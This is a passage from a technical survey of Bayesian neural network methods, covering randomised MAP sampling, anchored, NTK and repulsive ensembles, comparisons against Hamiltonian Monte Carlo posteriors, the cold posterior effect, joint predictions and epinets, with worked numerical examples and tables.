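With $z$ and $\tilde w$ both set to zero, the solution is the ordinary MAP estimate, so the procedure is known as randomised MAP sampling. To see that it samples from the posterior, write $X$ for the matrix whose rows are the inputs, and let $A=X^\top X/\sigma^2+I/\sigma_0^2$. The exact posterior is normal with mean $A^{-1}X^\top y/\sigma^2$ and covariance $A^{-1}$. Setting the gradient of the loss to zero gives

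$$\hat w=A^{-1}\left(\frac{X^\top(y+z)}{\sigma^2}+\frac{\tilde w}{\sigma_0^2}\right).$$

Since $z$ and $\tilde w$ are normal with mean zero, $\hat w$ is normal with the posterior mean. Its covariance is

$$A^{-1}\left(\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}+\frac{I}{\sigma_0^2}\right)A^{-1}=A^{-1}AA^{-1}=A^{-1}.$$

Each solution is therefore an exact, independent draw from the posterior. The noise has to stay fixed while a member trains, because it would average out if we redrew it at every step.

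Take one weight, unit noise, unit prior variance and four observations at the input 1. The solution is the sum of the four noisy targets and the prior draw, divided by 5. Five independent terms of variance 1 give it a variance of 5/25, or 0.2, which is the posterior variance. Leaving the targets alone reduces this to 1/25, or 0.04. The table also shows other sample sizes:

| Observations | Posterior, and ensemble with both changes | Prior draws only | Target noise only | Plain ensemble with weight decay |
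|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.0098 | 0 |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the prior draws when data are missing and from the target noise when data are plentiful.

The method is useful even for linear models, because the posterior covariance of a million weights has a trillion entries, while optimisation needs only gradients. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) credits the method to Papandreou and Yuille in 2010, and moves the noise from the targets into the penalty, which can reduce the variance of gradient estimates from small batches. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) gives an equivalent formula that adds a correction to a prior draw. Computing that correction directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number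 of observations.

### Prior functions and anchors

The proof relies on $\hat w$ being a linear function of the random draws, which is not true for a neural network. One can still follow the same steps with a network and see how close the result comes to a posterior sample.

Osband and colleagues considered two ways to include the prior draw. The first pulls each member's weights towards its draw, as above. The second, called a randomised prior function, makes each member the sum of a fixed random network and a trainable one. If the fixed network outputs 0.7 where the target is 1, the trainable network learns to output 0.3. Away from the data, the trainable network need not cancel the fixed one, so the members can differ. The two methods are equivalent in linear regression but not in neural networks.

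The experiments used reinforcement learning agents, each with an ensemble of networks that predicted future rewards. An agent followed one randomly chosen member for a whole episode. In one task, an agent makes $N$ moves to the left or right. Each move to the right reduces the reward by $0.01/N$, and only an agent that always moves right receives the final reward of 1. Random exploration needs about $2^N$ episodes to find this reward, which is about $10^{18}$ for $N=60$. With 20 members and prior functions, the learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. Pulling the weights towards random draws gave little or no benefit.

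Osband and colleagues suggest that this is because a network has far more weights than outputs, so a constraint on the weights may have little effect on the predictions. In another task, where agents had to swing up a pole and balance it, only the agent with prior functions ever earned a positive reward. If an agent has seen no rewards, resampling its data gives only more zeros, and every member may learn to predict zero everywhere. With prior functions, some members predict high rewards in places the agent has not visited. These results are good for exploration, but the experiments didn't compare the spread of predictions with a posterior. A newer proposal, *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026), puts the prior on the process that generates the data.

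Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, used the first version but left the targets alone. They call the prior draws anchors. If the prior and likelihood are normal in the weights, the covariance of an anchored ensemble is

$$\Sigma_{\text{post}}\,\Sigma_{\text{prior}}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{\text{post}},$$

which is 0.2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.04 in the example with four observations. Drawing the anchors with a variance of 5 instead of 1 would restore the correct 0.2. With 100 observations, however, the anchors would need a variance of 101. The right variance depends on how informative the data are about each weight, which is infeasible to work out in advance for a network.

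Pearce and colleagues found two cases in which ordinary anchors are enough. One is a weight that has no effect on the fit, such as the output weight of a ReLU unit that is inactive on all the training data, and the other is a group of perfectly correlated weights. If the noise variance in the model with one observation at (1, 1) is reduced to 0.01, the two weights become almost perfectly correlated in the posterior, and each has a variance of 0.50 under both the posterior and the anchored ensemble. But the prediction at (1, 1) has a standard deviation of 0.10 under the posterior and only 0.007 in the ensemble. Anchoring can therefore give the right spread away from the data but miss most of the uncertainty at the data, which matters more when the data are noisy.

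In small regression problems, the predictions of anchored ensembles looked very similar to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and of the Gaussian process that a ReLU network approaches as it widens. On Boston Housing, the KL divergence between the ensemble's predictions and the Gaussian process's fell as Pearce and colleagues added members and widened the networks, but a small difference remained with 40 networks of 1,024 units each.

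### The variance missing at infinite width

A sufficiently wide network, with suitably scaled weights, trains almost as if it were linear in its weights. But a plain ensemble of such networks does not sample from a posterior, even without noise, unlike the ensemble in the linear example. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains why.

Write $f_0$ for the function a network computes before training, and $\Theta(x,x')$ for the inner product of the gradients of its output with respect to the weights at two inputs. This is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step at $x'$ changes the prediction at $x$. At infinite width it stays constant during training. With squared error and a single training example $(x',y')$, the trained network is

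$$f(x)=f_0(x)+\frac{\Theta(x,x')}{\Theta(x',x')}\big(y'-f_0(x')\big).$$

This would be a posterior draw if $f_0$ came from a Gaussian process with covariance $\Theta$, or a multiple of it. At infinite width $f_0$ does come from a Gaussian process, but its covariance $K$ includes only the last layer's contribution to $\Theta$. For example, suppose that at each input $K$ is 1 and $\Theta$ is 2, and that between the two inputs $K$ is 0.5 and $\Theta$ is 0.6. The variances at the new input are:

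| Distribution of the prediction | Variance |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior, prior covariance $K$ | 0.75 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.79 |
| Exact posterior, prior covariance $\Theta$ | 1.82 |

The plain ensemble matches neither posterior. He and colleagues add the missing variance with a fixed random function,

$$\delta(x)=\nabla_w f(x,w_0)^\top w^*,$$

where $w_0$ is the member's starting weights and $w^*$ is a second random draw of the weights with its last layer set to zero. The starting function $f_0+\delta$ then has covariance $\Theta$, and each trained member is an exact sample from the corresponding posterior at infinite width. For noisy data, they also add noise to the targets and pull the weights towards their starting values. They prove that the modified ensemble is never less uncertain than the plain one in this limit.

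Using $\Theta$ as the prior covariance is a choice, though. Most work on Bayesian neural networks assumes independent normal priors on the weights, which give the covariance $K$ in the same limit. Compared with the posterior under $K$, the plain ensemble slightly overestimates uncertainty and the modified one overestimates it by much more. Training only the last layer would give exact posterior samples under $K$, but the earlier layers would stay random. The theory also assumes that the features a network computes barely change during training, which is often untrue of networks of practical size.

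He and colleagues tested the method on 20 points in two clusters, using networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. The modified ensemble closely matched the exact posterior under $\Theta$. Plain ensembles and Osband and colleagues' weight-pulling method gave narrower ranges away from the data.

### Repulsion between members

The methods so far randomise each member's training problem. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, instead make the members push each other apart. Suppose the members are spread over weight space with density $q(w)$. The KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior falls fastest, in the Wasserstein sense described earlier, if each member moves with velocity

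$$\nabla\log p(w\mid D)-\nabla\log q(w).$$

The first term alone gives ordinary MAP training. The second pushes each member away from regions where the others are concentrated, and has the same effect on the overall distribution as the random noise in Wild and colleagues' analysis. When $q$ equals the posterior, the two terms cancel everywhere and the members stop moving.

In the example with a posterior variance of 0.2, a member at distance $u$ from the mean is pulled towards it with strength $5u$. If the members are normally distributed with a variance of 0.04, the repulsion is $25u$, so they spread out. At a variance of 0.2, the repulsion is also $5u$ and balances the pull.

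Nobody knows $q$ exactly, so D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate it by placing a smooth bump on each member and adding these up. The estimate becomes exact only with infinitely many members, and is likely to be crude with five or ten members and millions of weights. The repulsion also has to match the entropy of $q$. Wild and colleagues add a different repulsion to the random kicks and prove that their ensemble converges to a unique distribution, but this distribution is not the Bayesian posterior.

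Since members with different weights can compute the same function, D'Angelo and Fortuin also tried repulsion between the members' outputs on batches of training inputs. On a small regression problem, this gave results very close to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, including high uncertainty between two clusters of data. Repulsion between weights has the more direct proof, but like a plain ensemble, it did not widen the spread of predictions between the clusters.

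*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) uses repulsion between outputs to save computation. The ensemble members share every layer except the last. This gave the fastest predictions of the methods Klein compared, but the weights in the shared layers don't vary between members.

### Whether the repaired ensembles predict better

The repairs help on some of the usual benchmarks and hurt on others. Pearce and colleagues compared anchored ensembles with Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' published results on ten regression datasets. The anchored ensembles had a better log likelihood on four, including the three with the least noise, and the plain ensembles did better on the other six, one of them by a tiny margin. The plain ensembles estimate a separate noise level for each input, which gave them an advantage on noisy data. Getting closer to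 a posterior is not enough if the model describes the noise badly. Even the exact Gaussian process scored worse than the plain ensembles on four datasets, although on two of those it had trained on only part of the data.

Anchoring made predictions on unfamiliar inputs less confident but also reduced accuracy. Pearce and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on pictures of clothing and counted how often they gave some class a probability of at least 90%. On handwritten digits, this happened 10.4% of the time without anchors or weight decay and 4.1% with anchors. Accuracy on clothing fell from 89.0% to 88.0%.

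He and colleagues found a similar trade-off. They trained networks on the first 700,000 records in a dataset of flight delays from 2008 and tested them on later flights. The modified ensembles did slightly worse than plain ones on flights soon after the training period and better on flights further from it. On MNIST, the modified ensembles' error was about 0.2 percentage points higher. But on a mixture of digits and letters, where every prediction for a letter counted as wrong, their error among predictions with at least 60% confidence was over 15% lower. They had no such advantage when trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a mixture of its images and photographs of house numbers. The researchers also had to tune the scale of the random functions, which can itself trade performance on familiar inputs for performance on unfamiliar ones.

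Repulsive ensembles also gave mixed results. The detection columns below show how often an unfamiliar image ranked as more uncertain than a familiar one. The unfamiliar images were digits for the networks trained on clothing images and house numbers for those trained on CIFAR-10.

| Training data and method | Accuracy | Detection by total entropy | Detection by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, plain | 91.1% | 95.8% | 97.5% |
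| Clothing, repulsion between weights | 91.2% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Clothing, repulsion between outputs | 91.3% | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10, plain | 85.6% | 84.3% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10, repulsion between weights | 85.9% | 83.8% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10, repulsion between outputs | 84.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

D'Angelo and Fortuin write that all their methods improve on plain ensembles in accuracy and diversity. On CIFAR-10, however, repulsion between outputs lowered accuracy, and the plain ensemble's total entropy was the best detector of house numbers.

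All these tests score one prediction at a time, which may hide the main benefit of the repairs. Suppose one network gives heads a probability of 100% on every toss of a coin, and another gives it 0%. Their average is 50%, the same as the prediction of a single network that gives heads 50% on every toss. But the probability of two heads in a row is 50% under the pair and 25% under the single network, because the first toss changes only the pair's prediction for the second. Scoring joint predictions, which cover several outcomes together, can therefore reveal differences in epistemic uncertainty that separate scores miss.

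Dwaracherla and colleagues measured both kinds of prediction on artificial classification problems with 100 input features. Neither plain ensembles nor ensembles with prior functions were statistically distinguishable from one network on single predictions. Plain ensembles did somewhat better than one network on joint predictions, and adding prior functions improved joint predictions significantly. Results were similar on CIFAR-10 with ensembles of 100 networks, except that both kinds of ensemble also improved single predictions slightly.

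They also tested whether randomising the data helps once the members have prior functions. They proved that in linear regression, no single scale for the prior draws can give the right spread in every direction in weight space if the data are much more informative about some directions than others. With uniform noise and well-tuned prior functions, the bootstrap added little. When they gave wrong labels to a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training images in five of the ten classes, prior functions alone gave almost no improvement over a plain ensemble of ten networks. Adding a mild bootstrap, which kept each example with a probability of 75% or 90%, clearly improved the joint predictions.

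## Tests against near-exact posteriors and in decisions

Most of the comparisons with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo so far involved small networks and inputs with one or two dimensions. In 2021, researchers ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on modern image and text classifiers. Their samples can be used to test which low-compute methods come closest to the posterior of a realistic network, and whether those methods also predict best.

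### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on modern networks

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled the roughly 270,000 weights of a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the weights of a text classifier on IMDB film reviews. They left out batch normalisation and data augmentation, two common practices that make the likelihood unclear. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal signals using the other images in the same batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the others. Data augmentation trains the network on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image.

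Moving from one sample to the next took about 70,000 passes through the training data, compared with a few hundred for an ordinary training run. The CIFAR-10 run took more than 50 million passes on 512 of Google's TPU chips.

Izmailov and colleagues compared each method's predictions with the reference using agreement and total variation. Agreement is the share of test images for which both choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, so predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) are 0.2 apart. The table below gives rounded results for CIFAR-10. Its first row compares one chain of the reference sampler with the other chains, which shows how much of the difference is sampling error.

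| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one chain | 90% | 94% | 0.07 | 71% |
| Sampler using small batches | 89% | 92% | 0.11 | 79% |
| Deep ensemble | 88% | 92% | 0.12 | 77% |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 86% | 89% | 0.14 | 75% |
| One ordinary network | 83% | 85% | 0.19 | 71% |

The deep ensemble came closer to the reference than the mean-field Gaussian did, and about as close as the small-batch sampler, which is designed to converge to the posterior. This result is the best evidence so far for Wilson and Izmailov's ranking of ensembles above variational methods. But every low-compute method was further from the reference than one chain was from the others, so none of them reproduced the posterior predictive distribution.

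On clean images, the methods closest to the reference were the most accurate. On corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, the reference did no better than a single ordinary network and much worse than the ensemble.

### Whether the samples represent the posterior

Even 50 million passes don't guarantee that the sampler has converged, so Izmailov and colleagues checked using $\hat R$, which compares the variance of all the chains pooled together with the average variance within each chain. It is close to 1 if the chains sample similar values. For the predicted probabilities, $\hat R$ was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. It was also below 1.1 for most individual weights, but very large for some, so the chains were sampling from different regions of weight space.

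Lucius Bushnaq argues in *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training* that this undermines the whole comparison. The posterior is a distribution over weights, so a chain sampling it should spend more time in a large region of good weights than in a small one. Chains could give similar predictions while all spending too long in small regions, and Bushnaq expects networks from those regions to generalise poorly.

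Failure to mix in weight space is harmless when chains stay in different copies of the same peak, which differ only in the order of their hidden units. $\hat R$ will be large, but the predictions will still be correct. Bushnaq is right, though, that comparing chains can't reveal an error they all share. His other reason for suspicion is weaker, because he takes the paper to have found that Bayesian averaging generalises worse than ordinary training, when it found this only for shifted inputs. An exact posterior is guaranteed to predict best on average only if the prior and likelihood describe how the data arise, and corrupted test images break that condition.

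### Ensembles of dropout networks

Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, used the published samples to test a combination of dropout and ensembles. They trained 50 networks with dropout, kept it on at prediction time and ran each network once. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

| Measure | Reference | Plain ensemble | Dropout ensemble |
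|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.7% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| Agreement with the reference | – | 92.5% | 94.1% |
| Calibration error (points) | 5.9 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 71.1% | 78.5% | 76.3% |
| Agreement on corrupted images | – | 79.8% | 83.1% |

On CIFAR-100, adding dropout to the ensemble raised its agreement with the reference from 71.4% to 77.2%. Part of this gain may reflect accuracy, which rose from 62.8% to 68.5%, because two accurate classifiers will often choose the same class. Accuracy can't explain all of it, since on corrupted CIFAR-10 images the dropout ensemble was less accurate than the plain one but still agreed with the reference more often.

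Balabanov and colleagues chose the dropout rates to match the near-exact reference posterior, so their experiment shows how close dropout ensembles can get when such a posterior is available for tuning, which is rare. On a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs, ordinary dropout ensembles did worse than plain ensembles. A variant that swaps between two trained sets of weights, instead of setting units to zero, came closest to the reference.

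On CIFAR-10, moving closer to the posterior raised accuracy on clean images by two percentage points, but it doubled the calibration error and lowered accuracy on corrupted images. On CIFAR-100, it improved calibration.

### Cold posteriors

A year before the large Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had questioned whether the posterior was worth approximating at all. They compared posteriors at different temperatures $T$, defined by

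$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big(p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}.$$

The ordinary posterior has $T=1$. A lower temperature sharpens it, as if every example had appeared $1/T$ times and the prior were also narrower. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the MAP estimate. If the posterior is normal, a temperature of $T$ multiplies its standard deviation by $\sqrt T$, so at $T=0.0001$ the posterior is a hundredth of its correct width.

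Wenzel and colleagues used a small-batch sampler with two refinements to make it more accurate. They averaged 27 sampled networks for CIFAR-10 and seven for IMDB. At $T=1$, the temperature of the ordinary posterior, the averages predicted worse than one network trained in the usual way, which reached 92.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Lower temperatures improved predictions, a result known as the cold posterior effect. On CIFAR-10, temperatures below 0.1 improved accuracy, cross-entropy and calibration, and even at 0.0001 the average beat both the ordinary posterior and the single network. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

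Other researchers had already cooled their posteriors. A 2016 sampler ran at $T=1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, because of an implementation mistake. Others had multiplied the KL term in variational inference by factors between 0.5 and 0.00001, which has a similar effect. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T=1$.

The direction of the effect is surprising because statisticians usually recommend temperatures above 1, which widen the posterior, when a model may be misspecified. The earlier example, where the noise was three times larger than assumed, is such a case.

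### Why cooling might help

Wenzel and colleagues first checked whether their sampler was at fault. They generated data from small networks drawn from the prior, so that $T=1$ had to be best on average. Both their sampler and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo predicted best at $T=1$. Changing the batch size in the CIFAR-10 experiment didn't remove the effect. But the synthetic test used networks with ten units per layer, so it is only limited evidence about a 20-layer classifier.

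Data augmentation is one possible cause of the cold posterior effect. Wenzel and colleagues trained on flipped and shifted photographs but counted each photograph once in the likelihood. If the altered copies carry extra information, each photograph should count more than once, and cooling roughly corrects for the undercounting. One earlier group counted each photograph five times, which amounts to $T=1/5$. Izmailov and colleagues found little sign of the effect without augmentation and concluded that augmentation largely causes it. But Wenzel and colleagues' text classifier showed the effect without augmentation. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) report in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* that Nabarro and colleagues also found the effect can persist when the likelihood handles augmentation properly.

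A second explanation, from Adlam, Snoek and Smith's *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020), is that the usual priors imply far more label noise than standard benchmarks contain. If we believe that relabelling a training photograph would almost always give the same answer, a model that assigns too much probability to label noise learns too little from each label. Aitchison adds a mechanism in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). Suppose a photograph enters the dataset only if three people independently agree on its label. If each gives that label with probability $p$, all three do so with probability $p^3$, so the example should count as three observations.

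In Gaussian process regression, a cold posterior is exactly the ordinary posterior of a model with less noise and a smaller prior variance. The earlier model with one weight, four observations and unit variances has a posterior variance of 0.2, which falls to 0.02 at $T=0.1$. Setting the noise and prior variances to 0.1 instead gives $1/(4/0.1+1/0.1)$, which is also 0.02, and leaves the posterior mean unchanged. Adlam and colleagues note that classification has no direct equivalent. According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), modelling the label noise correctly reduces the cold posterior effect but doesn't eliminate it.

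The prior over the weights is a third possible cause of the effect. When Wenzel and colleagues drew image classifiers from a standard normal prior, a typical draw gave high probability to the same few classes for every photograph, which is not a plausible belief to hold before seeing the data. But changing the prior's variance didn't remove the effect. Fortuin and colleagues had more success with heavy-tailed priors, which allow occasional large weights, but Izmailov and colleagues found that accuracy under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo depended little on the prior's scale or shape.

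The newest experiments suggest that crude approximations can also produce the effect. Cheng and colleagues trained networks on three image datasets without augmentation, using four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. The choice of prior made little difference, but the inference method mattered much more. Bayes by Backprop and IVON, which both use mean-field Gaussians, improved markedly when cooled, while repulsive ensembles changed little.

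This fits the earlier example of two correlated weights, in which the mean-field Gaussian gave the well-determined prediction almost twice the correct variance. Odgers and colleagues (2026) show that cooling can partly correct such errors. Cheng and colleagues found that the mean-field methods had the lowest accuracy even at their best temperatures. They tuned the other settings for validation accuracy with a limited budget, so more tuning may change the exact ranking.

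*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) connects several of these causes through one condition, that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the posterior underfits. Underfitting here means roughly that the posterior gives too much weight to settings that fit the data poorly. For example, assuming noise with a standard deviation of 3 when it is really 1 makes the posterior for an average three times too wide, and $T=1/9$ corrects it. If the assumed noise is too small, cooling makes the error worse. Unrecognised augmentation, overestimated label noise and an overly strong prior could all lead to underfitting.

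None of these explanations accounts for every case. If the likelihood overstates the noise, it is better to fix the likelihood than to cool the posterior, because the ordinary posterior can then again represent what someone should believe. If cooling instead compensates for a poor approximation, the temperature that predicts best on validation data may not give the right amount of disagreement on unfamiliar inputs.

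### Why exact averaging can fail on shifted inputs

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, which Izmailov and other colleagues published later in 2021, gives a more specific explanation of the failure on corrupted images. Some pixels near the corners are black in every MNIST training image, so the data carry no information about the weights attached to them. As in the earlier model with two regions of inputs, the exact posterior leaves those weights as spread out as the prior, while weight decay shrinks them to zero. The difference in weights affects predictions only when a test image has noise in those pixels.

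Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class log odds of 3, or a probability of 95%. Noise then raises 100 black pixels to 0.3. In a MAP network, the weights on those pixels are zero and the prediction stays at 95%. If the weights have a standard normal posterior, the noise shifts the log odds in each sampled network by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3. About 16% of the networks then choose the wrong class, and the average probability of the correct class falls to about 80%.

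In this linear model, the errors cancel over many samples and the average still favours the correct class. They may not cancel in a deep network, because the disturbance passes through nonlinear layers. The same disturbance can arise when pixels in the training images vary but always satisfy a linear relation, such as summing to a constant.

The calculation follows correctly from the prior, so the problem is the prior. Under independent normal priors, a speck in the corner of an image might change which digit the image shows, which people would consider unlikely. The paper proposes priors with less variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary, and these made the exact posterior more robust to many kinds of shift.

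This shrinkage protects the predictions here, although it looked like a defect in the two-region model because it removed an ensemble's disagreement. Whether an unconstrained weight should go to zero or keep its prior spread depends on whether the unfamiliar feature matters, which the training data can't show.

### Benchmarks under shift

Before these posterior samples existed, researchers judged methods by how well they predicted as test data became less like the training data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known comparison, and it covered images, text and advertising clicks. The image tests applied many kinds of corruption at increasing strength.

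Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift grew. Some methods that were well calibrated on familiar data, such as temperature scaling, were poorly calibrated on shifted data. Temperature scaling adjusts a trained network's confidence with a single number fitted to held-out data, and is unrelated to the temperature of a posterior. Deep ensembles did best on most measures, and around five members gave much of the benefit. Variational inference looked promising on small images but was hard to get working on larger datasets.

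That study helped establish ensembles as the standard choice, and Gillis and Trappenberg still rate them the gold standard. They also give some single-network methods their top rating for detecting unfamiliar inputs. These methods measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data.

More recent tests in particular fields partly confirm the ranking. Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, trained small networks to reproduce a formula used in simulations of turbulent flow. The formula has no noise and gives the right answer everywhere, so they could measure errors outside the training range. Their ensemble of 40 networks had the best log likelihood in both tests outside that range. The Gaussian process was slightly more accurate than the ensemble there, and inside the range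 its typical error was about a twentieth of the ensemble's.

Monte Carlo dropout was the least accurate method, but the comparison provides little evidence about the spread of its predictions because the reported dropout rate was 0.1%. At that rate, a network with 40 hidden units keeps all of them in about 96% of passes.

Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, compared eight methods on detecting irregular heart rhythms and estimating blood pressure from optical pulse sensor data. The best method depended on the task, the measure of reliability and whether they assessed reliability over the whole test set or over smaller groups of predictions. They argue that reliability within small groups is especially important in medicine, because a clinician may have only a few measurements from each patient.

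### Joint predictions and exploration

As the earlier coin example showed, models that agree on each individual prediction can still differ in their joint predictions. The difference affects decisions whenever one outcome would reveal something about others. Suppose two slot machines each have a 50% chance of paying 1 on the next play. Machine A pays with 50% probability on every play, independently of earlier plays. Machine B either always pays or never does, with even odds. Someone with 100 plays who always uses A can expect 50. Someone who tries B first, and switches to A if B doesn't pay, can expect 74.75.

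Thompson sampling gets most of this gain without planning ahead. The agent chooses B about half the time until it has tried B once, and then knows which machine is better. Its expected total is about 74.5. An agent whose model has no epistemic uncertainty treats the two machines as identical and has no reason to choose B.

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) generates data from random networks, so methods can be compared against the correct predictive probabilities. Some popular Bayesian methods predicted single inputs accurately but made poor joint predictions, and the quality of the joint predictions determined performance in decision problems. Outcomes at unrelated inputs usually give little information about each other, so later tests made each batch by repeating two randomly drawn inputs.

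The group also proposed a general description of networks that make joint predictions, in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021). Such a network takes an ordinary input $x$ and a random index $z$. Its joint prediction for several inputs is

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_k\mid x_1,\dots,x_k)=\mathbb E_z\left[\prod_{i=1}^{k}p(y_i\mid x_i,z)\right].$$

The same $z$ applies to every input, so one outcome can be informative about another. In dropout, $z$ is the mask. In an ensemble it is the member's index, and in a Bayesian network it determines the sampled weights. Drawing a new mask for each input would remove the dependence between outcomes without changing the prediction for any single input.

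The definition doesn't require a prior or a posterior over weights. Osband and colleagues' method, the epinet, is a small extra network that takes $z$ and the internal features of an existing network and adds a correction to its output. Part of the correction is a fixed random function, like the prior functions described earlier. They report that networks with an epinet made better joint predictions than ensembles of hundreds of members, with orders of magnitude less computation. The version of the prediction claim that matters for choosing actions is therefore about joint predictions, and a method can do well on them without a distribution over all its weights.

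A method that estimates uncertainty well on a fixed dataset may also update its estimates too slowly for an agent that keeps learning. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, tested many approximate posteriors for Thompson sampling. Several that had worked well in ordinary prediction did badly, partly because their uncertainty estimates converged too slowly as new data arrived. A simple hybrid that trained a network in the usual way, then did exact Bayesian linear regression on the features from its last hidden layer, was more robust.

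The cold posterior effect also appears in agents. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested a Bayesian agent at five temperatures on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and found that lower temperatures went with higher scores. Cooling understates the uncertainty that the agent uses to explore, but it may still raise scores by improving reward predictions, since a poor prior can do more damage when an agent has seen little data. A high score therefore doesn't show that the agent's uncertainty was right.

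### Robots that request demonstrations and help

Robot policies provide a recent practical test. A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements, which it learns from demonstrations. To choose which new demonstrations to collect, Römer and colleagues trained two policies separately and requested demonstrations where the two policies disagreed most. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took at least 22% fewer demonstrations than the other strategies Römer and colleagues compared.

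Keller and colleagues asked whether the second policy was necessary. They took the internal features that a single policy computes for a scene and calculated the posterior variance of a Gaussian process that had observed the training scenes. This variance is close to 1 far from every training scene and close to 0 at one of them. It doesn't depend on the observed outputs, so it requires no further training. On ten simulated household tasks, with three runs for each method, the results were:

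| How the robot chose demonstrations | Success after 15 rounds | Extra GPU time per round |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.7% | – |
| Römer and colleagues' disagreement measure | 61.9% | 43.8 minutes |
| Another measure of disagreement between two policies | 64.4% | 44.6 minutes |
| Gaussian process variance, one policy | 65.7% | 1.0 minute |

Three runs are too few to rank the last three methods, but all three did better than random choice. Keller and colleagues also let the robot hand over to a stronger policy in the situations where it was most uncertain. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect hindsight scores 1, Römer and colleagues' measure scored 0.48, the Gaussian process scored 0.50, and a simple count of the demonstrations the robot had seen of each task scored 0.52.

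Most of the benefit therefore came from recognising which tasks the training data covered. When the robot had to choose among different starting positions within one task, Römer and colleagues' measure scored only 0.07 and the best Gaussian process version 0.11. Chance variation between attempts made this choice hard. In a further experiment, Keller and colleagues altered the camera images, instructions and other inputs, using changes of a kind the stronger policy had trained on. There, the Gaussian process version that used features close to the robot's action output gave better choices within a task than ensemble disagreement did.

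## Weight noise learned by minimising a loss

Bayes by Backprop learns how much noise to put on each weight, and the KL term in its objective stops the noise from vanishing. If someone who distrusts priors drops that term, gradient descent on the data loss alone usually shrinks the noise to zero.

### Why the noise collapses

Write a weight as $w=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal random number. Near a minimum where the loss $L$ has curvature $h$, the expected loss is

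$$\mathbb E\big[L(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]\approx L(\mu)+\tfrac12 h\sigma^2,$$

which is lowest at $\sigma=0$. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies $\sigma$ by $1-\eta h$ at every step. With $\eta=0.01$ and $h=1$, a standard deviation of 0.5 falls to about 0.003 after 500 steps, however few examples there are. With a flat prior and unit noise, a Bayesian would need about 90,000 observations to be that certain.

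The conclusion also holds without the quadratic approximation. An average of losses can't be lower than the lowest loss, so the best distribution puts all its probability on a best-fitting setting of the weights, as *Generalized Variational Inference* points out. The noise will therefore shrink unless something other than the loss prevents it.

If a weight has no effect on the training loss, the curvature $h$ is zero and the weight's noise can keep its starting value. *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) uses this deliberately. It trains a distribution over the weights by maximising the expected log likelihood, with no KL term. For linear models with more weights than the data can determine, it proves that stochastic gradient descent behaves as if the objective penalised the Wasserstein distance from a prior, with the starting distribution acting as that prior. The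 result resembles a plain ensemble without weight decay, which keeps its initial spread in directions the data don't constrain and has none elsewhere.

### Noise learned from rewards

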